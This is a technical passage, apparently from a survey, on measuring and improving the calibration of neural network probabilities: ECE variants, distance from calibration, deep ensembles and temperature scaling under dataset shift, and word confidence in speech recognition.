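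The choice of bins can also change which correction looks best. Nixon and colleagues applied eight corrections to a CIFAR-10 network and ranked them under 32 versions of the calibration error. Temperature scaling ranked first under ordinary ECE but fifth under ECE with equal-count bins. They also compared the rankings produced by different numbers of bins, from 10 to 50. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. Equal-count bins thus give more stable rankings, but they still depend a good deal on the number of bins.

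A second improvement comes from meteorology and subtracts the expected chance gap. For a bin with n predictions and accuracy a, the debiased squared gap is

(a − confidence)² − a(1 − a) / (n − 1)

In the example with ten predictions at 0.9, this is 0.010 if all ten are right, −0.010 if nine are right and −0.008 if eight are right. Averaged over all possible results, it is exactly zero, as it should be for a calibrated model. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions needed for a good estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. Without the subtraction, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of bins.

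Roelofs and colleagues propose a third method, which chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with one bin and adds more, keeping an equal number of predictions in each, as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. In their realistic simulations, the method's average bias was about a third smaller than that of the debiased estimate. The debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated models.

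The automatic method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. In the example with confidences of 0.82 and 0.98, two bins would break this assumption, so the method would stop at one bin and report an error of zero. This makes it a poor choice for a network that may be more confident in its less accurate predictions.

### Classes that ECE leaves out

In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a diagnostic system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. Suppose it gives these probabilities to 100 patients, of whom 50 have the benign tumour, 30 the aggressive cancer and 20 something else. The system's top prediction is benign, with confidence and accuracy both at 50%, so its ECE is zero even though the aggressive cancer is three times as common as predicted.

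The classwise calibration error includes such mistakes. It sorts the probabilities for each class into bins separately and averages the results over all K classes:

classwise error = (1/K) × Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) × |frequency_bk − probability_bk|

Here n_bk is the number of cases whose probability for class k falls into bin b, and N is the total number of cases. The frequency is the share of cases in the bin that belong to class k, and the probability is the mean probability the network gave class k in those cases. In the example, the errors for the three classes are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the classwise error is their average, 0.13. Nixon and colleagues call this measure static calibration error. Their adaptive calibration error is the same average, but the bins for each class are chosen to hold equal numbers of cases.

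With many classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, and so are most of the gaps. For 1,000 classes, even a network that is always wrong with a confidence of 1 has a classwise error of only 0.002. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. The results then depend on the threshold as well as the bins.

Another version of ECE also uses only the top prediction but calculates the error separately for each predicted class. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning cut ordinary ECE from 2.4% to 0.7%, but cut the per-class error only from 3.0% to 2.1%. Ordinary ECE averages over classes, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others, and histogram binning fits that same average. On ImageNet, the error after histogram binning was 1.5% by ordinary ECE and 18.1% by the per-class version. The ImageNet validation set has only about 50 images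 per class, so much of the 18.1% is probably due to chance.

### The distance from calibration

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with ECE that unlimited data would not fix. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, one always negative and the other always positive. A model that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.49 for the negative cases and 0.51 for the positive ones, its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49, although each output has changed by only 0.01. The binned ECE of this second model is 0.49 with an even number of equal-width bins, because a boundary at 0.5 separates the two outputs, and 0 with a small odd number, because both outputs fall in the same bin.

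One proposed alternative to the usual calibration error is the distance from calibration, which is the average change in outputs needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated model. In the example it is 0.01. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that changing a model's outputs by a given average amount changes this distance by at most that amount.

Calculating a model's distance from calibration exactly requires knowing the inputs, but most calibration measures use only outputs and labels. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based on outputs and labels alone can do better than a quadratic approximation of this distance. Ignoring constant factors, two models with the same measured value can have distances as different as 0.01 and 0.1.

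The smooth calibration error, which they also used in 2023 to study training losses, is as good as this limit allows. It weights the differences between labels and outputs by a function whose slope can be at most 1. In the example, this function can change by at most 0.02 between 0.49 and 0.51, so the smooth calibration error is only 0.0049. Without the slope restriction, the result would be 0.49, the same as ECE. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes that removing the restriction gives ECE in general, and *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) still describes the smooth calibration error as essentially the best approximation of the distance.

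A model with a small distance from calibration can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the model outputs 0.51 for the negative cases and 0.49 for the positive ones. Its distance from calibration is still 0.01, but a user who acts whenever the output is above 0.5 is wrong every time. The ECE of 0.51 would have been a better warning for that user. The distance is more useful for checking whether a small adjustment would calibrate the model.

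For researchers who want to keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting ECE. This gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With ten bins, however, the added width is 0.1, more than the ECE of most networks in the 2017 study, so the bound is too loose for comparing well-calibrated networks.

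### Comparing pairs of predictions

Kernel-based measures avoid bins by comparing predictions in pairs. They subtract each prediction's confidence from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then multiply the two differences in each pair, giving more weight to pairs with similar confidences.

A prediction made with confidence 0.7 differs from the outcome by −0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. For two such predictions, the product of these differences is 0.09 if both are right, −0.21 if only one is, and 0.49 if neither is. If 70% of such predictions are right, the products average to zero. If only 50% are right, the average is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap between confidence and accuracy. A positive average over many pairs is therefore a sign of miscalibration, and researchers can use it to test whether a model is perfectly calibrated.

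The kernel is the function that sets the weights. Błasiok and colleagues show that the Laplace kernel, whose weights fall exponentially as the difference in confidence grows, gives a measure that is reliably related to the distance from calibration, while the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel does not.

Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, a measure that needs neither bins nor a kernel. It sorts all predictions by their probability, takes the difference between outcome and probability for each one, multiplies the differences of neighbouring predictions and averages the products. Its expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error. The shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, provided the true frequency does not fluctuate too much.

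In tests on four pretrained classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, rankECE was closer to the reference value than the binned estimates for all four. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but not for the other two. The reference value was a debiased binned estimate based on 50,000 reviews, so the comparison is not fully independent of binning. rankECE is for two-class problems, but an analyst can apply it to confidence by treating right and wrong predictions as the two classes.

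Kernel smoothing also avoids bins. It estimates the accuracy at each confidence from a weighted average of nearby predictions. Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced a measure based on this idea in 2023, called smooth ECE, which is different from the smooth calibration error. Smoothing has its own setting, the width of the neighbourhood. Roelofs and colleagues tested an earlier smoothing method and found that it had the lowest bias of the methods they compared for perfectly calibrated models, but the highest for realistic ones.

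### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins, but it measures more than calibration. If p is the true frequency among the cases with output q, the expected score over all outputs is

Brier score = average of (q − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which is low if the model separates the cases into groups where the outcome is nearly certain. Meteorologists often split the refinement term into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is what the refinement term would be if the model gave every case the same output. Resolution measures how much the outcome's frequency in each group differs from its overall frequency.

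In the earlier example of a classifier with 100 predictions at three confidence levels, the refinement term (0.1797) equals the uncertainty (0.1924) minus the resolution (0.0127).

If the classifier instead reported its overall accuracy of 0.74 as its confidence every time, its ECE would fall from 0.07 to zero, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.1865 to 0.1924 because it would lose all its resolution. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* describes calibration errors as improper scores that do not measure refinement.

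Splitting the score still requires bins. If a model's outputs are continuous, the analyst has to estimate p for each output, which raises the same problems as ECE, and only the total score avoids them.

### What a calibration report should contain

An ECE value is hard to interpret without knowing the number of test predictions, the number of bins, and whether the bins have equal widths or equal counts. Reporting the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have on the same test set also helps. An analyst can estimate this by drawing artificial labels from the model's own probabilities, as Kull and colleagues did in their tests of calibration.

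A report should also give intervals for the calibration error. Kumar and colleagues calculated theirs with the bootstrap, drawing 1,000 samples from the test data with replacement and measuring the error on each. Such intervals show how much the estimate varies but do not correct its bias. The report should also include a proper scoring rule, such as NLL or the Brier score, and a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, to cover what ECE leaves out.

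*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, reports the ECE with fifteen equal-count bins, the Brier score with its three parts, and the slope and intercept of a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits. The slope is the factor that Cox estimated in 1958. The study calculates calibration separately for each held-out group of images and averages the results, because overestimates in one group could otherwise cancel underestimates in another.

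The ECE of 0.07 for the classifier with 100 predictions is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences would have an expected ECE of 0.05. The intervals for the separate bins are more informative. Of the 50 predictions at 0.95, 42 were right, which gives a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.92 for their accuracy. This interval lies below 0.95, so these predictions are very likely overconfident. The intervals for the other two bins include their stated confidence.

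## Averaging several networks, and tests on shifted data

Temperature scaling and its relatives correct the probabilities of one trained network. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead train several networks for the same task and average their probabilities. Engineers already used such ensembles to win accuracy contests, and the new question was whether averaging also improves the probabilities. A deep ensemble takes five steps:

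1. Choose the number of networks, M. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a strictly proper loss such as NLL.
4. For a new input, compute the softmax probabilities of every network.
5. Average them class by class, and predict the class with the highest average.

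The original method also has an optional step, adversarial training, which adds training examples altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. It helped on images of handwritten digits but made little difference on images of house numbers once the ensemble had several members.

The networks differ only because they start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order. A random forest also trains each tree on its own random sample of the training examples, but doing this made the neural networks worse. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.

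Suppose three networks classify an input as "cat" or "dog" and assign probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40 to "cat". The average is 0.76, so the ensemble predicts "cat" with less confidence than two of its members.

### Why averaging cannot hurt the average NLL

The ensemble's NLL is never higher than the mean NLL of its members. The function −ln p is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its curve never runs below the curve. The function's value at an average is therefore at most the average of its values:

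−ln((p_1 + … + p_M) / M) ≤ (−ln p_1 − … − ln p_M) / M

Here p_m is the probability that network m gives to the true class. If the animal is a cat, the three networks have NLLs of 0.02, 0.11 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.35, while the ensemble has an NLL of 0.27. If it is a dog, the mean is 2.24 and the ensemble's NLL is 1.43. The inequality holds for every example, so it also holds for the test set. The same argument works for the Brier score because squaring is convex too. An ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it does here on the cat.

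Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the gain from averaging up to ten networks on ImageNet. The error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. NLL fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79, so five networks gave most of the improvement. Higher accuracy can also lower NLL, so these numbers alone don't show that the ensemble was better calibrated.

### Monte Carlo dropout

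An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training and storage as one network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) describes Monte Carlo dropout, a way to average many predictions from a single network. Dropout reduces overfitting by setting the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training, with a new random choice for every example. Engineers normally switch it off when the network makes predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and average the results. This doesn't change the network, so the method works with any network already trained with dropout.

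The theoretical argument for the method is Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian prediction averages over all possible weights, with more influence for weights that the training data make more probable, but this is infeasible for real networks. Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout fits a simple approximation to the Bayesian distribution over weights, for a model called a deep Gaussian process, and that each random pass draws one set of weights from that approximation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. They argue that any sensible approximation to the Bayesian distribution has to depend on the data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate without using the data.

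In tests on digits and house numbers, deep ensembles had lower error, NLL and Brier scores than Monte Carlo dropout with one pass for each network in the ensemble. Dropout saves training time and storage, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for predictions, because each pass takes as much as running one member of an ensemble.

### Doubt within networks and disagreement between them

An average of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Every member may give 0.5, or half the members may give 0.99 and the other half 0.01. Entropy separates the two cases:

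entropy of the average = mean entropy of the members + mean divergence of the members from the average

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues sum over the members to measure disagreement. With two classes, an average prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693. If every member gives 0.5, all of that entropy is uncertainty within the members. If the members are split evenly between 0.99 and 0.01, only 0.056 is uncertainty within the members and 0.637 is disagreement.

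Uncertainty within each member's prediction reflects inputs that are ambiguous in themselves, such as a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement between members reflects how little the training data determine the right weights. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. A single network's softmax output cannot show disagreement. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 far from the training data. An ensemble may be less exposed to this problem. If three members predict one class and two predict another, each with confidence near 1, the average confidence in the first class is only about 0.6.

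Agreement among an ensemble's networks doesn't prove that an input is familiar, though. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### The 2019 benchmark on shifted data

A temperature fitted on clean photographs may be wrong for blurred ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling hold up when the test data move away from the training data. They compared the methods on five kinds of data:

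- handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts
- CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity each
- newsgroup messages, with ten topics for training and ten others as shifted data
- 37 million records of online advertisements, in which they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones
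- DNA sequences from ten known and sixty unknown classes of bacteria.

Ovadia and colleagues tested a single network with and without temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They also tested versions that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. On images, the methods that use random sampling averaged the outputs of 128 passes through the network for each prediction.

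The table shows the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the 80 corrupted versions of each image test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
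| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On clean and mildly corrupted images, most methods had a similarly low ECE. As the corruption grew, accuracy and calibration got worse for every method. Temperature scaling still gave better calibration than no correction, but its ECE rose steeply. The ensembles were the best calibrated and most accurate on strongly corrupted images.

Monte Carlo dropout has good results in the table, and on ImageNet it brought confidence closer to accuracy, but it did not make the predictions better overall. Its median Brier score there was 0.754, worse than the single network's 0.733 and the ensemble's 0.667.

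Temperature scaling made calibration worse on the advertisement data, and the ensemble did not improve it either. The median ECE was 9.7% for the single network, 11.3% after temperature scaling and 10.0% for the ensemble. The ensemble did have the best median Brier score, although dropout scored better once more than 60% of the entries were random.

Variational inference gave the best results on shifted digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on clean ones. It was also hard to train on larger problems, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on digits does not carry over to other data. Ensembles also did best on the newsgroup and bacteria data. But on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right in fewer than 65% of the cases where its confidence was at least 0.9.

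Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, which might explain their advantage. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network. Neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. On CIFAR-10, results kept improving as they enlarged the ensemble to 50 networks, but five networks, the number Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had recommended, gave most of the gain.

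### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

In the earlier two-class example, a network had a logit gap of 3 and an accuracy of 80%, so a temperature of 2.16 gave the correct confidence of 0.8. If blur lowers the accuracy to 60% but the logit gap only to 2.5, the same temperature gives a confidence of 0.76, which is 16 points too high. The right temperature would be 6.17, but the engineer can find it only with labelled blurred images.

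An ensemble has some protection against overconfidence on the blurred images because its members may make different mistakes, and their disagreement lowers the average confidence. This requires no new labels. The size of the reduction depends on the data, and it was not enough for the advertisements.

Newer single networks also stay better calibrated on shifted images. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers lost calibration more slowly than other families as corruption increased, both with and without temperature scaling. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on shifted images, the reverse of the result on clean images. The architectures that were best calibrated on clean images also tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones. In the 2019 comparison, calibration on clean data was a weak predictor of calibration under shift. Both results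 can be right, because the 2019 study compared methods for improving a given network, while the 2021 study compared architectures.

### Why ensembles of calibrated networks are underconfident

Averaging networks' probabilities can make the ensemble less confident than its members are on average, an effect on calibration that early studies mostly missed. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40, and the third gives "dog" 0.60. The members' confidences in their own choices are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.83, but the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is only 0.76. The ensemble's confidence can never be higher than the members' mean confidence, because no member gives the ensemble's choice a higher probability than its own choice.

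An ensemble, however, is usually more accurate than its members are on average. If each member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, averaging their predictions lowers confidence while raising accuracy, so the ensemble is underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) also proves that if mean confidence equals accuracy for both the members and the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. A calibrated ensemble that is more accurate than its members must therefore consist of overconfident networks.

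The problem concerns confidence in the predicted class, not the average probability of each class over all images. If one test image in ten shows a cat and every member gives "cat" an average probability of 10% over all images, the ensemble's average probability for "cat" is also 10%.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) calculates how much confidence averaging removes when there are two classes. It subtracts the Brier score a model would have if its probabilities were true from the model's actual Brier score. The result is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. The ensemble's value equals the average of its members' values minus twice the variance of their probabilities. If three members give probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40 for an input, the variance is 0.066, so averaging lowers the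 value for that input by 0.13. If the members are calibrated but differ at all, the ensemble's value is therefore negative, and the more they differ, the more underconfident the ensemble is.

They then tested the effect with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
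| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the corrected networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Ensemble of the original networks, corrected after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

The original networks were overconfident, so averaging improved their calibration. The corrected networks were already nearly calibrated, and averaging them raised the ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. More than half of this error comes from a 7.6-point rise in accuracy without a matching rise in confidence. Early studies used overconfident networks, so it was easy to conclude from them that averaging improves calibration in general.

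Networks trained with mixup are often underconfident already, and averaging them can make their calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery trained such networks on only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, although the probabilities improved overall, with the Brier score falling from 0.464 to 0.432. Monte Carlo dropout has the same effect. On the full CIFAR-100, with mixup, the ECE was 4.9% for single dropout networks and 9.1% for their averaged predictions. The translation models with label smoothing fit the same pattern, as their calibration worsened with each model added to the ensemble.

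### Calibrating before or after averaging

An engineer can combine temperature scaling with an ensemble in three ways:

- Fit a separate temperature for each network, then average the corrected probabilities.
- Fit one shared temperature that gives the average the lowest NLL, and apply it to every network before averaging.
- Average the original probabilities, then fit one temperature to the average.

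Averaged probabilities have no logits, but temperature scaling can use their logarithms instead. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, at T = 0.5, averages of 0.76 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog" are squared to give 0.58 and 0.06, then divided by their sum to give 0.91 and 0.09. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature was below 1, so the averages were underconfident.

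They found that separate temperatures gave worse results than a shared temperature or scaling after averaging, which performed about equally well. A shared temperature works because it leaves each network slightly overconfident, and averaging then removes about that much confidence. They recommend scaling after averaging because it is simpler. It also needs few labels. In their small-data experiments on CIFAR-10, 50 held-out images were enough to reduce the ECE from about 14% to about 3%.

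Wu and Gales compared scaling before and after averaging for ensembles of four kinds of network on CIFAR-100. For LeNet, the ECE was 11.6% without scaling, 3.2% with scaling before averaging and 2.2% with scaling afterwards. For the three deeper architectures, the ECE differed between the two orders by at most 0.25 points, which is within the variation between runs. The order matters much less when the engineer chooses the temperatures for the ensemble as a whole rather than for each network separately. Scaling afterwards also has the advantage that it never changes the ensemble's prediction, according to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025).

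Wu and Gales chose their temperatures by ECE instead of NLL, which risks lowering the ECE while making the probabilities worse by a proper score such as NLL. This happened with an ensemble of 100-layer DenseNets, where scaling after averaging lowered the ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised the NLL slightly, from 0.670 to 0.685.

It is less clear whether a temperature fitted to an ensemble on clean data still calibrates it on shifted data. Rahaman and Thiery added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and got an ECE of 15.1% without temperature scaling and 1.7% with it. But these networks were trained with mixup and were already underconfident on clean data. The noise lowered their accuracy, which may have brought it closer to the scaled confidence. The test also covered only one kind of corruption on one data set, so it is weak evidence for other cases.

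### Comparing methods at their best temperatures

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, object to comparing methods before correcting each one's temperature. If one method has a higher NLL only because it is overconfident or underconfident overall, fitting a single temperature on held-out data can remove the difference. A ranking made before this correction, at T = 1, may then reflect incidental effects of training.

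Their main example is test-time augmentation, which gives each member of an ensemble a differently cropped or mirrored copy of the image. On ImageNet, this made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their NLL. After temperature scaling, the ensembles with augmentation had a better NLL than those without. On several networks, the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods over ordinary training also shrank or disappeared after scaling.

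By this standard, the 2019 benchmark is not quite fair, because it compared a single network with temperature scaling to ensembles without it. This objection is limited, however, because Ashukha and colleagues tested only data from the same source as the training data, where a fitted temperature remains valid. When the data shifts and the new data has no labels, the best temperature is unknown, and a user has to keep the one fitted beforehand.

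Ashukha and colleagues also warn against comparing models by the AUROC for finding their own errors. Suppose model A is right on 90 of 100 images and has a confidence of 0.9 on all of them. Its AUROC is 0.5. Model B has the same confidence on 80 correct and 10 wrong predictions, and makes 10 further errors with a confidence of 0.3. It is less accurate than A, but its AUROC is 0.75 because the extra errors are easy to find. They suggest removing the same share of predictions from each model, least confident first, and comparing accuracy on the rest. With 10 predictions removed from each model, B is right on 80 of 90 images, or 89%, and A is still right on about 90%.

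Their preferred measure, NLL at the best temperature, adds little to a ranking by accuracy because its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95 across their models.

### Cheaper ensembles and large models

Ashukha and colleagues compared methods that need less compute than training many separate networks. For each method, they measured how many independently trained networks it would take to match its NLL after temperature scaling. Many methods that averaged dozens of predictions matched only a few independent networks. Dropout and variational inference were among the weakest, and snapshot ensembles did best. Snapshot ensembles save copies of one network at several points in a long training run, and the learning rate rises and falls between copies so that each ends up with different weights. They kept improving with more copies on the CIFAR data sets but soon stopped improving on ImageNet,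 perhaps because of a poorly chosen learning rate.

Test-time augmentation needs even less compute, since it uses one network and no extra training. On ImageNet, averaging one network's predictions over several random crops came close to a deep ensemble that averaged the same number of predictions. Another option is to distil the ensemble into a single student network.

Averages that take little compute need temperature scaling as much as those that take more. In 2025, Qian and colleagues extended their curved version of temperature scaling to Monte Carlo dropout. They tried correcting the separate predictions, and also combining them into a single prediction before correcting it. Both ways, they report better calibration than with an ordinary temperature and equally good detection of unfamiliar images.

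Whether an ensemble of large models is worthwhile depends on how much it improves on a single model, since five networks need five times the memory and computation of one. Rahaman and Thiery point out that ensembles are hardest to build when training sets are large, which is also when calibration problems tend to be milder. Some large pretrained classifiers, such as the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested in 2025, are already underconfident. Averaging several of them might well raise accuracy, but it would lower their confidence further, so the ensemble would need a temperature below 1.

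## Word probabilities in speech recognition and statistical machine translation

Unlike an image classifier, which assigns one class to each image, a speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, in which some words may be right and others wrong. An automatic train timetable service, for example, needs a way to check whether it recognised the station name correctly, even if it got another word wrong. In the 1990s, speech engineers therefore began to work on confidence scores for single words.

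The recognisers of that time scored a candidate sentence w for a recording x with two models:

score(w) = p(x | w) × p(w)

The acoustic model supplies p(x | w), which measures how well the sentence fits the sound. The language model supplies p(w), the probability of the sentence as text. The recogniser outputs the sentence with the highest score.

*Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues, 2001) starts from the problem that a recogniser's scores rank sentences but do not show how likely a word is to be correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a sentence given the recording is its score divided by p(x), the overall probability of the recording. The recogniser never computes p(x), because it is the same for every candidate sentence and so doesn't affect their ranking.

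### From sentence scores to word probabilities

Wessel and colleagues estimate p(x) by adding up the scores of all the candidates the recogniser kept. Dividing each score by this total gives probabilities that sum to one.

| Candidate | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| meet me at nine | 0.00010 | 0.5 |
| meet me at five | 0.00006 | 0.3 |
| meet us at nine | 0.00004 | 0.2 |

A word's posterior probability is the total probability of all candidates that contain it in a given place. "Nine" is in the first and third candidates, so its posterior is 0.7. The posterior is 0.8 for "me" and 1.0 for "meet" and "at". Each of the four words is more probable than the sentence they form, which has a probability of 0.5.

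A posterior of 1.0 for a word means only that every remaining candidate has that word in the same position. If the speaker said "meet me by nine" but the recogniser discarded that sentence early on and kept only candidates with "at" in place of "by", "at" still gets 1.0.

A list of candidate sentences can miss many alternatives. Ten places with two possible words each give 1,024 sentences, which a word graph can store with twenty edges. Each edge carries a word and its part of the score, and each path through the graph is a candidate sentence.

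The forward-backward algorithm computes the posteriors without listing the paths. It works through the graph once from the start, adding up the scores of all the ways to reach each edge, and once from the end, adding up the scores of all the ways to finish the sentence after that edge. Multiplying these two sums by the edge's own score gives the total score of all the paths through the edge. Suppose two partial paths with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 lead to an edge with a score of 0.5, and two endings with scores of 0.4 and 0.1 follow it. The four paths through that edge have a total score of 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0075. If the scores of all the paths in the graph add up to 0.015, the posterior of the edge is 0.0075 / 0.015, or 0.5.

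In speech, a word's position is a span of time, and a graph often contains several copies of a word with slightly different start and end times. If one copy of "nine" has a posterior of 0.4 and another, starting 0.02 seconds later, has 0.3, each looks doubtful on its own. Wessel and colleagues therefore sum the posteriors of copies that overlap in time.

Using English, German and Dutch recordings, Wessel, Macherey and Ney found in the earlier paper *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (1999) that posteriors from word graphs were better than posteriors from n-best lists. Both were clearly better than acoustic stability and hypothesis density, two measures that are not probabilities. Acoustic stability is how often a word reappears in the output when the recogniser repeats its search with different weights for the acoustic and language models. Hypothesis density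 is the number of competing words in the graph at the same moment.

### The confidence error rate

To test a confidence score, Wessel and colleagues tag each word as correct if its confidence is above a threshold and as incorrect otherwise. They choose the threshold on separate data. The confidence error rate is the share of words with the wrong tag. Its baseline is the rate from tagging every word as correct, which equals the share of the recogniser's words that are wrong. Words the recogniser left out have no confidence score and do not count.

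Wessel and colleagues tested the posteriors on five corpora, one Dutch, one German and three English. The posteriors from word graphs were the best measure, with a confidence error rate 19% to 35% below the baseline. If 20% of a recogniser's words were wrong, these reductions would lower the confidence error rate from 20% to between 13% and 16.2%.

These results are evidence of discrimination, not calibration. Squaring both the threshold and every posterior would make the probabilities very different but leave all the tags unchanged.

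The measure can also miss useful information, because it falls below the baseline only if the confidence score picks out words that are more likely to be wrong than right. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, accuracy was 84%, 70% and 55% at the three levels of confidence. If these predictions were words, tagging any of the three groups as incorrect would create more errors than it removed, so the confidence error rate would stay at the baseline of 26%.

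### The acoustic scaling factor

Posteriors computed directly from the recogniser's scores are usually far too extreme. The acoustic model divides a recording into short frames, typically a hundred per second, and multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. Neighbouring frames sound much alike, so the model counts nearly the same evidence many times, as naive Bayes does with duplicated features. A candidate that scores slightly better in each frame therefore scores enormously better over the whole sentence, and a few candidates receive most of the probability.

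Raising the three probabilities in the table to the tenth power and dividing each result by the sum of the results has a similar effect. The first candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.994. The posterior of "nine" rises from 0.7 to 0.994, and that of "five" falls from 0.3 to 0.006.

The acoustic scaling factor α counteracts this by raising the acoustic score to a power below 1:

scaled score(w) = p(x | w)^α × p(w)

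Taking the square roots of the three probabilities shows the direction of the effect. The roots are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, and dividing each by their sum gives the candidates probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The posterior of "nine" is then 0.68.

Taking square roots in this way is the same as temperature scaling with T = 2. But the acoustic factor applies to only one part of the score. Wessel and colleagues also tuned it to reduce tagging errors rather than the NLL, so the resulting probabilities are not necessarily calibrated.

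The factor can reduce tagging errors because it is applied before the summation, so it can change the order of the words' posteriors. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.4 and contains "nine", and three others have 0.2 each and contain "five". The posterior is 0.6 for "five" and 0.4 for "nine". If all four probabilities were squared and renormalised, the posterior would be 0.43 for "five" and 0.57 for "nine". Rescaling the word posteriors after the summation could not have reversed their order.

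### Normalised cross entropy and later corrections

Speech researchers also used a measure that depends on the confidence values themselves. Normalised cross entropy (NCE) compares the NLL of the word confidences with that of a constant:

NCE = 1 − NLL / NLL_0

Here the outcome for each word is whether it is right, and NLL_0 is the NLL if every word were given the same confidence, namely the share of words that are right. A perfect score is 1, a score of 0 means the confidences are no better than this constant, and a negative score means they are worse.

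The 100 predictions have an NLL of 0.584. A constant confidence of 0.74 would give an NLL of 0.573, so the NCE is −0.02, even though correct predictions tend to have higher confidences than wrong ones. Replacing the confidences of 0.95 and 0.75 with the observed accuracies of 0.84 and 0.70 raises the NCE to 0.06. NCE therefore penalises overconfidence, unlike the confidence error rate.

Evermann and Woodland (2000) treated the posterior from a word graph as a score that needed correction and suggested using decision trees to correct it. Their methods improved the NCE and the share of words recognised correctly on broadcast news and telephone conversations.

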